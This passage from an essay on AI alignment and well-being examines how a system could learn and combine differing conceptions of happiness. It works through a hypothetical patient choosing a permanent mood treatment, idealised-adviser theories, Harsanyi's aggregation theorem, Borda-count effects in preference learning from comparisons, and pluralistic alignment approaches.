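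In this scheme, the strength and clarity of a wish count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of humanity could outweigh a weak and muddled wish held by 60 per cent. Yudkowsky meant the proposal as a first step, a way of asking people what kind of system they want, and he was already revising his rules for combining wishes when he finished the essay.

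The philosopher Connie Rosati's two objections to full-information accounts closely fit Naomi's case. *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) starts from choices, such as between a religious and a secular life, in which each option would make us a different person with different loves and hates. According to Norlin, her first objection is that what is good for a person must connect with what that person cares about, and a fully informed adviser may care about other things. For example, the adviser needs empathy to understand how someone's bluntness hurts her friends, but if that person has no empathy, the adviser's wishes may not move her.

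Rosati's second objection is that the adviser may be impossible. A life of close attention to other people develops different capacities from a life of determined insensitivity, whereas choosing between flavours of ice cream leaves our tastes much as they were. To appreciate both lives from the inside, a person would have to change so completely between them that no stable personality would remain to prefer either. Naomi's adviser would likewise have to appreciate endless serenity as a permanently serene person does and endless elation as an elated person does, and it is unclear whose preference would then decide between them.

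Norlin, one of several philosophers who have replied to Rosati, points out that Rosati shows the adviser is puzzling but doesn't prove it impossible. He suggests that full information could mean everything a person is capable of knowing. That makes the adviser easier to imagine, but Naomi may be unable to know what lifelong elation is like without living through it, in which case the adviser would lack the most relevant information.

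Rosati claims that such accounts identify a person with her present motivations, and so cannot properly guide choices about what kind of person to become. Beaulieu (1997) replies that these motivations include her personal ideals. Naomi might long to feel serene and also have the ideal of being someone who is still upset by a patient's death. Counting that ideal among her wishes would give the adviser a reason to warn her against the treatment.

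Sarch (2010) rejects the premise of the first objection, that something can be good for a person only if she is capable of caring about it. He examines five arguments Rosati gives for this premise and finds that none succeeds. If he is right, Naomi's indifference to an adviser's wishes doesn't show that those wishes fail to reflect what is good for her. But then it is less clear why her good should depend on anybody's wishes, even an ideal adviser's.

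Another doubt is whether reflection gives one answer. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists indeterminacy among the problems with letting an idealised version of yourself determine what you should value. What Naomi's idealised self values might depend on whether she imagined serenity or elation first.

Convergence between people is harder still. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, compares people who have done little moral reflection to walkers who have gone only ten metres from a common starting point. Their closeness now doesn't show that they will be close after a hundred miles. If two walkers' directions differ by one degree, they are 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and about 2.8 kilometres apart after a hundred miles. Present agreement about health and wealth may also be misleading, because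 these are useful for almost any goal. With more power, people would start to provide what each of them values for its own sake, and a life of maximum pleasure might look like featureless bliss with hardly any preferences left to satisfy.

The lack of convergence is less damaging to Yudkowsky's proposal than it first appears, because his system would leave options open where wishes diverge or are too unpredictable. In its early stages, it would call a programmer or shut down safely in such cases. He also requires much stronger evidence for pushing people towards something than for preventing a loss. In his example, if our distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, we shouldn't start filling our lives with it, but we should stop people from destroying it. By the same reasoning, a system uncertain about Naomi would keep both serenity and elation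 within her reach and advise against any treatment that ended her capacity for either.

### One correct conception

Societies have wrongly approved of slavery, so a culture's approval of a way of living doesn't make it good. Perhaps ideas of happiness can be wrong in the same way. Haybron follows a standard classification of theories of well-being into three kinds. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it is pleasant, and desire theorists hold that it goes well when people get what they want. Objective-list theorists hold that some things are good for us whatever we feel or want. The best known of these are Aristotelians, who think well-being lies in exercising our human capacities, which a contented person who never leaves the sofa doesn't do.

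Each theory implies different advice for Naomi. A hedonist would recommend either treatment, because the two states are equally pleasant. A desire theorist would ask what she wants, which again raises the questions about stated and reflective wishes. An Aristotelian would ask what she would do with her life in each state, and would probably worry that a nurse whom nothing could disturb would be worse at some of the things that make her life good.

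The theories also disagree about what a treatment must achieve. Haybron describes a deeply distressed woman who keeps so busy that most of her moments are pleasant, apart from occasional tearful breakdowns. She could be happy on the hedonist's account, but not if happiness is a person's whole emotional condition. In *Happiness and the Metaphysics of Affect*, Haybron (2022) recalls his earlier view that being happy consists partly in dispositions, such as a tendency towards a relaxed or cheerful mood. It is debatable whether someone whose mood nothing could alter would have such a tendency, since a tendency usually shows in how a person responds to events.

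People who believe in a correct conception don't have to prescribe the same mood for everyone. In *Happiness, the self and human flourishing*, Haybron (2008) argues that well-being depends on fulfilling our nature, which includes authentic happiness, and not on our attitudes. If people's emotional natures differ, a quiet life might fulfil one person and a lively life another, and the theory would still be objective. On that view, a mood that a drug imposed on Naomi might not be authentically hers.

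The main objection is that nobody knows which conception is correct, and designers would be likely to choose their own. Yudkowsky complains that people who propose a few moral principles for AI seldom ask what happens if they have chosen the wrong ones. He expects that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights himself, at least three would be mistaken. Designers also cannot cite the modern world's growing agreement as proof that they are right. Researchers at Forethought note that modern people get their values from modern society, so they would naturally see history as moving in the right direction.

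Defenders can reply that every rule for the system relies on some view about what matters. Someone who follows Naomi's stated ideal has already decided that her choices matter more than her pleasure. Yudkowsky concedes the point about his own proposal: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." This gives designers a good reason to state their values openly, but it doesn't show which values are right. A designer who thinks there is a correct conception but is unsure what it is needs a rule for acting under that uncertainty.

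### Acting where the conceptions agree

The conceptions agree on much in ordinary life. For example, someone who values calm, excitement, good fortune or the exercise of human capacities has reason to welcome a cure for a painful illness. A system could do much good by acting only where the conceptions agree, before it faced any hard choice.

A strict version of this rule would sometimes help nobody. The numerical model provides an example. Its rule A adds a tenth of a state's arousal to its valence, and its rule B subtracts the same amount. The table applies both rules to Naomi, to a patient with severe depression, and to mild and extreme versions of the treatments.

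| State | Valence | Arousal | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naomi now | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Depressed patient now | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.85 | −0.75 |
| Mild serenity | 1 | −1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Mild elation | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Extreme serenity | 1 | −10 | 0 | 2 |
| Extreme elation | 1 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

If the system acted only when both rules ranked the same option first, it would leave the depressed patient untreated, because rule A ranks elation first and rule B ranks serenity first, even though both rate every treatment far above no treatment. A more sensible version would permit any option that every conception ranks above leaving the person alone, and let the person choose among those. The patient could then have any of the four treatments. Naomi could have either mild treatment but neither extreme one, because each extreme state scores 0 under one of the rules, below her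 current score of 0.5.

But Rules A and B consider only feelings. Someone who thinks that grief is part of loving people would object to a treatment that kept Naomi serene at her father's funeral, and an Aristotelian would have similar doubts. If the system included these conceptions, it would probably not offer her even a mild permanent treatment. It might still offer one to the patient, because severe depression also damages the relationships and activities that these conceptions value. If a temporary treatment worked as well, it would be better for both of them.

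Each added conception can block more actions, so someone has to decide which conceptions count. A person who believed that each of us has a fixed stock of happiness to use up might object to every treatment in the table. Yudkowsky's suggestion that muddled objections should weigh less than clear ones helps a little, but someone would still have to judge which are muddled.

Inaction also has drawbacks. Researchers at Forethought imagine two moral views, each with a ranked list of improvements to the world. Both lists may begin with curing diseases and ending extreme poverty, but eventually they stop overlapping, and acting on one may then rule out what the other view values most. If most of what is worth achieving lies beyond that point, a system that always waited for agreement would miss most of it. People who could have benefited would also grow old while it waited.

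Despite these costs, the best of the five versions for permanent changes seems to be the one that requires a change to be an improvement by every serious conception. A permanent change can destroy what a rejected conception valued, while waiting usually leaves the choice open. For reversible matters, a person's stated ideal is a better guide, because the system can correct itself when the ideal changes. Reflection can help in both cases by uncovering new objections, even if it never leads to a single ideal.

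### Which date's conception counts

A culture's conception of happiness can change, as when Americans stopped using "happiness" to mean good luck. If a system had learned the American conception of happiness in 1812, when President Madison still used "happy" to mean fortunate, should it still follow that conception today?

If we apply Chalmers's test again and ban the word "happy", Madison's claim is that cheap food and good wages are good for a country, and most Americans today would agree. Much of the change may therefore be in what the word means. The question of dates arises only where people's values have changed as well, as they may have if Americans really do want calm more than they used to.

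Yudkowsky asks whether we should let "the past have a veto over the future." He imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad slavery had ended, but most would recoil from interracial marriage. If their conception had bound later generations, it would have preserved prejudices that many people now find appalling.

Always following the newest conception is also risky, because a system that writes children's stories and recommends music can influence what that conception becomes. And a newer conception is not better merely because it is newer. Oishi and colleagues linked the American change partly to advertisers who appealed to customers' emotions, and those appeals may have helped turn happiness into a private feeling.

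It seems reasonable to give authority to the people who will live with the result, at the time they live with it, while discounting changes that the system has caused. For a temporary effect, that usually means asking people now. But Naomi would live with a permanent treatment at forty, sixty and eighty. Older people in the pooled surveys wanted excitement less, so elation that suits her at forty might be more than she wants later.

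Naomi's treated self at eighty could not settle the matter, because the treatment would have shaped her opinion. Yudkowsky's proposal deals with this by giving weight now to objections that people would predictably make later. The relevant objections are those she would have made at eighty without the treatment. The system could estimate them by asking untreated eighty-year-olds who were much like her at forty, although they would have grown old in a different period and perhaps with a different idea of happiness.

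## Whether an average across cultures is a coherent target

A system advising Naomi can ask her what she wants. But many decisions, such as the mood of a children's programme or the default tone of a chatbot, affect large numbers of people at once, and no single setting will suit everybody. An average across cultures seems fair because it doesn't simply adopt one group's conception of happiness. Whether it is coherent depends on what the system averages: the feelings people want, the scores they give to outcomes, or the meanings of the word "happiness".

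### Feelings, scores and meanings

Suppose two friends are planning a holiday, and one wants to go to the coast and the other to a ski resort 300 kilometres inland. If they average the two locations, they will spend the week 150 kilometres from the sea, in a place neither of them chose. If each instead rates every possible destination and they choose the one with the highest average rating, they may end up at the coast, at the resort, or in a city they both like.

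If one group's ideal arousal is 0.4 and another's is −0.2, the average ideal is 0.1, even if nobody enjoys that mood. To average the groups' scores for each mood instead, a system needs to know how good each group finds every mood, not only which mood it likes best.

The meanings of "happiness" can't be averaged, because its feeling and fortune senses refer to different kinds of thing. There is no midpoint between a mood and a paid-off debt. Happiness isn't mostly luck just because most of the dictionaries that Oishi and colleagues consulted mention luck.

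A designer who defines happiness as half mood and half circumstances must first decide how much pleasant feeling a good harvest is worth, and neither meaning of the word settles that. The prosperous but gloomy farmer would be rated moderately happy, though nobody in his village described him that way. The designer could instead count people as happy only if they have both good feelings and good fortune, or if they have either. Speakers sometimes do blend two meanings in this way, but the result is a new concept that someone has to defend on its merits.

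Researchers who compare countries must also decide whether to average different measures of well-being. *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (2026) treats the well-being people express online and the well-being they report in surveys as separate quantities. It notes that the two may correlate only modestly because they capture different parts of well-being, not because either is wrong. Averaging the two into one index would hide that possibility.

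### A tie that a change of unit breaks

For a state of valence v and arousal a, the average of the earlier rules A (v + 0.1a) and B (v − 0.1a) is

(A + B)/2 = v.

Arousal cancels out of the average, so if the system can reach any arousal from −10 to 10, extreme serenity, extreme elation and every perfectly pleasant state between them all score 1. Yet each extreme is a bad choice by one of the rules.

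Now suppose that the people behind rule A report their scores in units half as large, so that all their numbers double. They still prefer the same states in the same order. The average becomes

(2A + B)/2 = 1.5v + 0.05a,

and the system chooses maximum arousal, which scores 2, while maximum quiet scores 1. If the people behind rule B had doubled their numbers instead, the system would have chosen maximum quiet. Doubling isn't even necessary. With A's numbers only 1 per cent larger, the average still rises slightly with arousal, so a system that maximises it goes all the way to 10.

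A natural remedy, rescaling each group's scores so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1, makes the average depend on which options are on the list. Suppose group A scores elation 1 and serenity 0, and group B does the reverse, so the two moods tie. Then agony is added to the list, and group A scores it −9 while group B scores it −1. After rescaling, serenity gets 0.9 from group A and 1 from group B, while elation gets 1 and 0.5. Serenity now averages 0.95 and elation 0.75, although the only change was adding an option that both groups rank last.

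Worst-case rules, which choose the state whose lowest score is highest, have their own drawbacks, and their results also depend on the units. Such a rule picks neutral arousal with the original units, but an arousal of about −3.3 if A's numbers are doubled.

### How far apart the ideals are

Straight-line rules have no ideal except the furthest point a system can reach. Many people probably want a certain amount of arousal and like a state less the further it is from that amount. A bell-shaped score describes this. For a group whose ideal arousal is m, let

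score = exp(−(a − m)²/2).

A group's ideal scores 1, and a state one unit away scores 0.61. The curve's width, 1, represents how tolerant the group is of departures from its ideal. The table gives the average of two groups' scores when their ideals lie equally far on either side of 0.

| Ideals of the two groups | Average score at the midpoint | Average score at either group's ideal |
|---|---|---|
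| −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| −1 and 1 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| −2 and 2 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

When the two groups' ideals are no more than two widths apart, the midpoint is the best state for the groups taken together, and averaging ideals gives the same answer as averaging scores. Beyond that distance, the average score is still well defined, but it dips in the middle, so maximising it no longer gives a compromise. With ideals at −2 and 2, averaging the ideals gives a mood that both groups find poor, while averaging the scores gives one group's ideal and leaves the other group with a score of 0.0003. The larger group gets its ideal even if it has only 51 per cent of the people.

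Extending the concept of happiness can move groups' ideals further apart. In the ordinary range, arousal runs from −1 to 1, so two groups' ideals are at most two widths apart in this example, and the midpoint is safe. Once a system can reach 10, a group that wants as much excitement as possible has its ideal at 10, while a group that wants only a moderate amount keeps its ideal where it was. So averaging might keep working for some pairs of groups and fail badly for others.

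Surveys of ideal affect can't show which pairs of cultures an average would suit, because they measure how much of a feeling people want, not how quickly a state becomes worse for them as it departs from that amount. The d of 0.32 between European Americans and East Asians compares the gap in their ideals with the variation among individuals, not with how much departure from an ideal people tolerate. A gap that is small by this measure could still matter a great deal to people who tolerate little departure.

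### What comparable answers compare

A researcher who averages ideals across groups needs their answers to have the same zero as well as the same units, but most of the scales Tsai and colleagues tested passed only the test for units. If one group habitually marks everything 0.4 points too low, the average of two groups' ideals will be 0.2 points too low.

The difficulty also arises between neighbouring countries and on different subjects. *Analysis of classroom silence behaviors among Chinese and Korean undergraduates* used a questionnaire on why students stay silent. A one-point difference meant about the same thing in both samples, but the same score did not indicate the same underlying level, so the study compares relationships between answers and treats differences in averages with caution.

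A scale may pass both tests even if groups differ in how they answer. If one group rated "excited", "enthusiastic" and "elated" each half a point lower out of modesty, and the three words reflected the wish to feel that way equally strongly, the modesty would be mistaken for a weaker wish.

Even if equally strong wishes produced equal marks everywhere, a system still couldn't treat the marks as amounts of welfare. Two women may both mark 4 for excitement, though one finds a dull month mildly disappointing and the other finds it unbearable. The same excitement would do much more for the second woman. According to *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022), assuming that everyone turns happiness into a number in the same way means assuming that we can compare one person's welfare with another's, which economists and philosophers widely dispute.

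Some researchers try to correct for differences in how people use rating scales. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) gave about 3,350 online workers calibration questions with the same correct answer for everybody. Asking everyone to rate the length of one line would be an example. They found that people used the scales in substantially different ways, and that these differences were related to demographic characteristics. Another method has people rate the well-being of the same imaginary characters. If a Japanese respondent gives a character 3 and an American gives her 4, the researcher adjusts the respondents' ratings of their own lives to account for the difference.

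Researchers can adjust for differences in how people use a rating scale by asking everyone to rate the same imaginary character. With happiness, that adjustment could erase the difference a welfare-learning system needs to find. Suppose the character is a prosperous but gloomy farmer. A respondent who takes happiness to mean good fortune may rate him 5, and one who takes it to mean a feeling may rate him 2, though both use the scale identically. The researcher would then mistake a disagreement about what happiness means for a difference in how they use the scale.

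Averaging across cultures also requires more precise information than most research on well-being does, because it depends on the size of one group's gain relative to another's loss. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) reports experiments in which people treated the steps on a scale as only mildly uneven, so that moving from 3 to 4 meant nearly the same as moving from 7 to 8. The paper then repeats over 40,000 estimates from more than 80 economics papers, allowing for this unevenness. The direction of an effect on well-being hardly ever changed, but its size relative to other effects was unreliable.

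### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi published an argument in 1955 that a collective score must be a weighted sum of individual ones. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which criticises the idea, describes the argument as the usual technical case for having AI follow people's combined preferences.

The theorem starts from people who can rank gambles as well as certain outcomes. If a person's choices between gambles are consistent in certain ways, she acts as if she gave each outcome a number, called its utility, and preferred the gamble with the highest expected utility (the average of the utilities, weighted by their probabilities). Harsanyi assumed that every person ranks gambles like this, that a planner does so too, and that the planner is indifferent between two gambles whenever everybody else is. It follows that the planner's utility for any outcome x is

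U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) + c,

where u₁ to uₙ are the individual utilities, w₁ to wₙ are fixed weights and c is a constant. To rule out negative weights, the planner must also favour whatever everyone favours.

A small example shows why the planner's utility must be a linear function of the groups' utilities. Suppose elation has a utility of 1 for group A and 0 for group B, serenity has 0 for A and 1 for B, and mild cheer has 0.5 for both. Both groups are then indifferent between mild cheer and a coin toss between elation and serenity. The planner must be indifferent too, so the planner's utility for mild cheer is exactly halfway between those for elation and serenity. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) proves the theorem by applying this reasoning to a whole table of utilities. It also notes that Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, which others later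 repaired in various ways.

The theorem shows that weights exist but doesn't determine what they are. Utilities derived from choices between gambles have no natural unit, so we can double every number in group A's column and halve its weight without changing the weighted sum. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that the theorem can't guarantee equal weights unless the scale of each person's utility already has a meaning. "Equal weights" in the two-rule example therefore had no meaning until someone chose the units.

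Another choice is whether to give equal weight to cultures or to people. If every culture gets the same weight, each of Iceland's roughly 400,000 inhabitants counts about 3,500 times as much as each inhabitant of China. If every person gets the same weight, the largest populations mostly determine the average.

Harsanyi's argument also requires everyone to agree about the probabilities, as *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out. Suppose group A gives elation a utility of 1 and serenity 0, group B gives the reverse, and both give mild cheer 0.6. A new treatment will produce either elation or serenity. Group A is 90 per cent sure of elation and group B is 90 per cent sure of serenity, so each expects 0.9 and wants the treatment. A planner that weights the groups equally gives elation and serenity 0.5 each, so it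 expects 0.5 whatever the true probability and prefers mild cheer. It would reject a treatment that both groups want, perhaps rightly, since they agree only because at least one of them is mistaken about what the treatment will do.

Fairness causes another problem. A planner who weights both groups equally is indifferent between certain elation, certain serenity and a coin toss between them. Many people would think the coin toss fairer because it gives both groups a chance, and the economist Peter Diamond raised an objection of this kind in 1967. A planner who agreed would no longer rank gambles by expected utility, so the theorem would not apply.

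*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if the planner nearly follows unanimous preferences, its utility is nearly a weighted sum of individuals' utilities. But the theorem assumes that every person already has a utility for every outcome, and hardly anyone has one for decades of unbroken serenity. The utilities to be summed may therefore not exist yet for the states that matter most to a powerful welfare-learning system.

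### When the average is really a vote

AI companies often avoid scores and ask raters which of two answers is better. They then fit a model that gives each answer a single score u and assumes that a rater prefers answer a to answer b with probability

e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)).

A gap of 1 between the scores means that raters prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73 per cent of the time. The model assumes that raters share one set of scores and that their choices differ only by chance. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters want different things and the system has no record of who made which choice, the model ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option credit for every comparison it wins.

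Suppose ten people compare three moods. Six mildly prefer elation and four strongly prefer serenity. Each mood appears in 20 comparisons, because each person compares it with the other two.

| Mood | Score from each of the six | Score from each of the four | Average score | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elation | 6 | 0 | 3.6 | 12 |
| Contentment | 5 | 3 | 4.2 | 10 |
| Serenity | 4 | 9 | 6.0 | 8 |

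Serenity has the highest average score, but a system that learned from the comparisons would rank elation first and serenity last. The comparisons record that the four prefer serenity, but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an admissions chatbot whose users are mostly rich. Most of them would rather not read about a grant for poor students, so the chatbot learns to leave out information that a minority badly needs.

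They also proved that no method can always recover the average from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. The two rankings agree in some cases, such as when people's disagreements are equally large and of the same kind for every option. Conceptions of happiness probably don't meet this condition, because people are likely to disagree more about extreme states than about mild ones.

Unlike an average, the Borda count doesn't depend on anyone's choice of unit, because it replaces each person's score for an option with the share of the other options that the person ranks below it. But the result does depend on which options people compare. Suppose we add two more quiet moods to the vote. The six rank both below serenity, and the four rank both between serenity and contentment. Serenity now wins 28 of its 40 comparisons and elation wins 24, so serenity comes first, although no one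 has changed their ranking of the original three moods.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) found the same sensitivity in a widely used training method that learns directly from comparisons. In one example, raising a third answer's share of the sampled alternatives from 2 to 4 per cent reverses the method's ranking of the other two. The paper also used a survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, and estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and others valued each answer. The Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, though it was no group's favourite, while the average ranked "not at all likely" first.

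Raters can also gain by lying. In the vote over three moods, the four could claim to prefer contentment to serenity. Contentment would then win 14 comparisons, elation 12 and serenity 4, so the four would get a mood they score 3 instead of one they score 0. A system that treated their answers as evidence about their welfare would conclude that hardly anyone cared for serenity.

Shirali and colleagues argue that a single system serving several groups should maximise a weighted average of their rewards, with equal weight per person as the natural choice. They reason that people's choices determine each group's rewards only up to an added constant. Adding 5 to all of one group's rewards changes none of its choices and doesn't affect how the average ranks the options, but it can change which group counts as worst off. However, their model fixes the unit of reward by how consistently people choose.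 A group that answers carelessly therefore gets smaller rewards, and less influence on the average, than a group that cares just as much but pays attention. *MixDPO* (2026) criticises existing methods for assuming that everyone's preferences are equally strong or reliable.

### Keeping the distribution

Some researchers try to preserve the variety of views instead of averaging them, an aim they call pluralistic alignment. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that AI should follow people's aspirations and not their flaws, distinguishes several versions. A system can set out the range of reasonable views, give answers in the same proportions as a population does, or adopt a particular perspective on request.

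For a question such as "What is happiness?", a system that answers in proportion gives people a more accurate picture of opinion than one averaged answer would. Acting in proportion is much worse. If 60 per cent of people want elation and 40 per cent want serenity, and the system hands out the two moods at random in those proportions, the share of people who get what they want is

0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52.

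Giving everybody elation would satisfy 60 per cent of people. A system that matches the overall distribution of wishes can still give most people something other than what they want, unless it knows who wants what.

Much recent work concerns how to learn the distribution. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model to estimate a spread of scores for each answer. When the data mixed two sets of raters, one judging helpfulness and the other harmlessness, the answers explained 53 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with 89 and 77 per cent when each set was used alone. The lower figure revealed that the raters were applying different standards, although the model had not been given that information. A welfare-learning system could use the same signal to find moods or lives that its sources disagree about.

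But comparisons give limited information about the spread, because doubling every average score and every spread in such a model leaves all its predicted choices the same. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that comparisons alone can't determine both the average and the spread, and that adding rough labels of an answer's quality can solve this. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, conclude that when raters differ in unknown ways, learning from them requires comparisons of three options instead of two.

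Asking people to rank three moods instead of two can distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. Suppose half of a population ranks elation above contentment and contentment above serenity, and the other half ranks them in the opposite order. If people compare only two moods at a time, they split evenly, just as they would if they had no preferences and chose at random. If they rank all three, nobody in the divided population puts contentment first, whereas about a third of people ranking at random would.

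Knowing who gave which answer also helps. Shirali and colleagues found that even two answers from the same person allow a system to correct part of the error. To learn the true average, a direct method needed every group's opinion on every item, and it could then use only the items on which all groups agreed. They proved that no such method can use the rest. The alternative, training separate reward models, requires more computing and storage.

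Other projects focus on whose views the system collects. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) trains a model towards measured distributions of human values, and criticises an earlier approach that relied on models imitating communities, because the quality of the imitations is hard to check. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) concentrates a limited number of human ratings on people whose preferences the system captures poorly or whose welfare its designers weight more heavily, and fills in the rest with AI judgements. The second approach would help with the people missing from the surveys of ideal affect, but the designers would still have to choose the weights.

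Keeping several groups' scores separate doesn't remove the need to choose, either. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) looks for policies that no group could improve on without making another group worse off. In the two-rule model, this rules out every state that is less pleasant than it could be. It leaves every state of maximum pleasantness, from the quietest to the most aroused, and these are the same states that tied under the average. *Position* argues that pluralism also needs minimum objective standards, and accepts that these would exclude many preferences people actually have. Its proposal faces the difficulty of deciding who sets the standards.

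*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes systems with a separate reward model for each segment of the population, and others that estimate each user's rewards from a handful of answers by assuming tastes vary along a few shared dimensions. For calm and excitement, tailoring to individuals is far more valuable than tailoring to cultures. Suppose individuals' ideals within each of two cultures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the cultures' averages are 0.32 apart, and each person's score falls as the mood moves away from her ideal, as in the bell-shaped example. The average score is then 0.703 with one mood for everybody, 0.707 with one mood per culture, and 1 with a mood chosen for each person. However wide we assume people's tolerance to be, choosing a mood for each culture achieves less than 3 per cent of the improvement that choosing one for each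 person would.

A system could tailor music, conversation and perhaps one day moods to each person, but people have to share a school's curriculum, a public holiday and the noise in a street, where one person's excitement can spoil another's calm. To make these shared choices, the system has to weigh people's gains and losses against one another, which requires a common unit that their answers don't supply.
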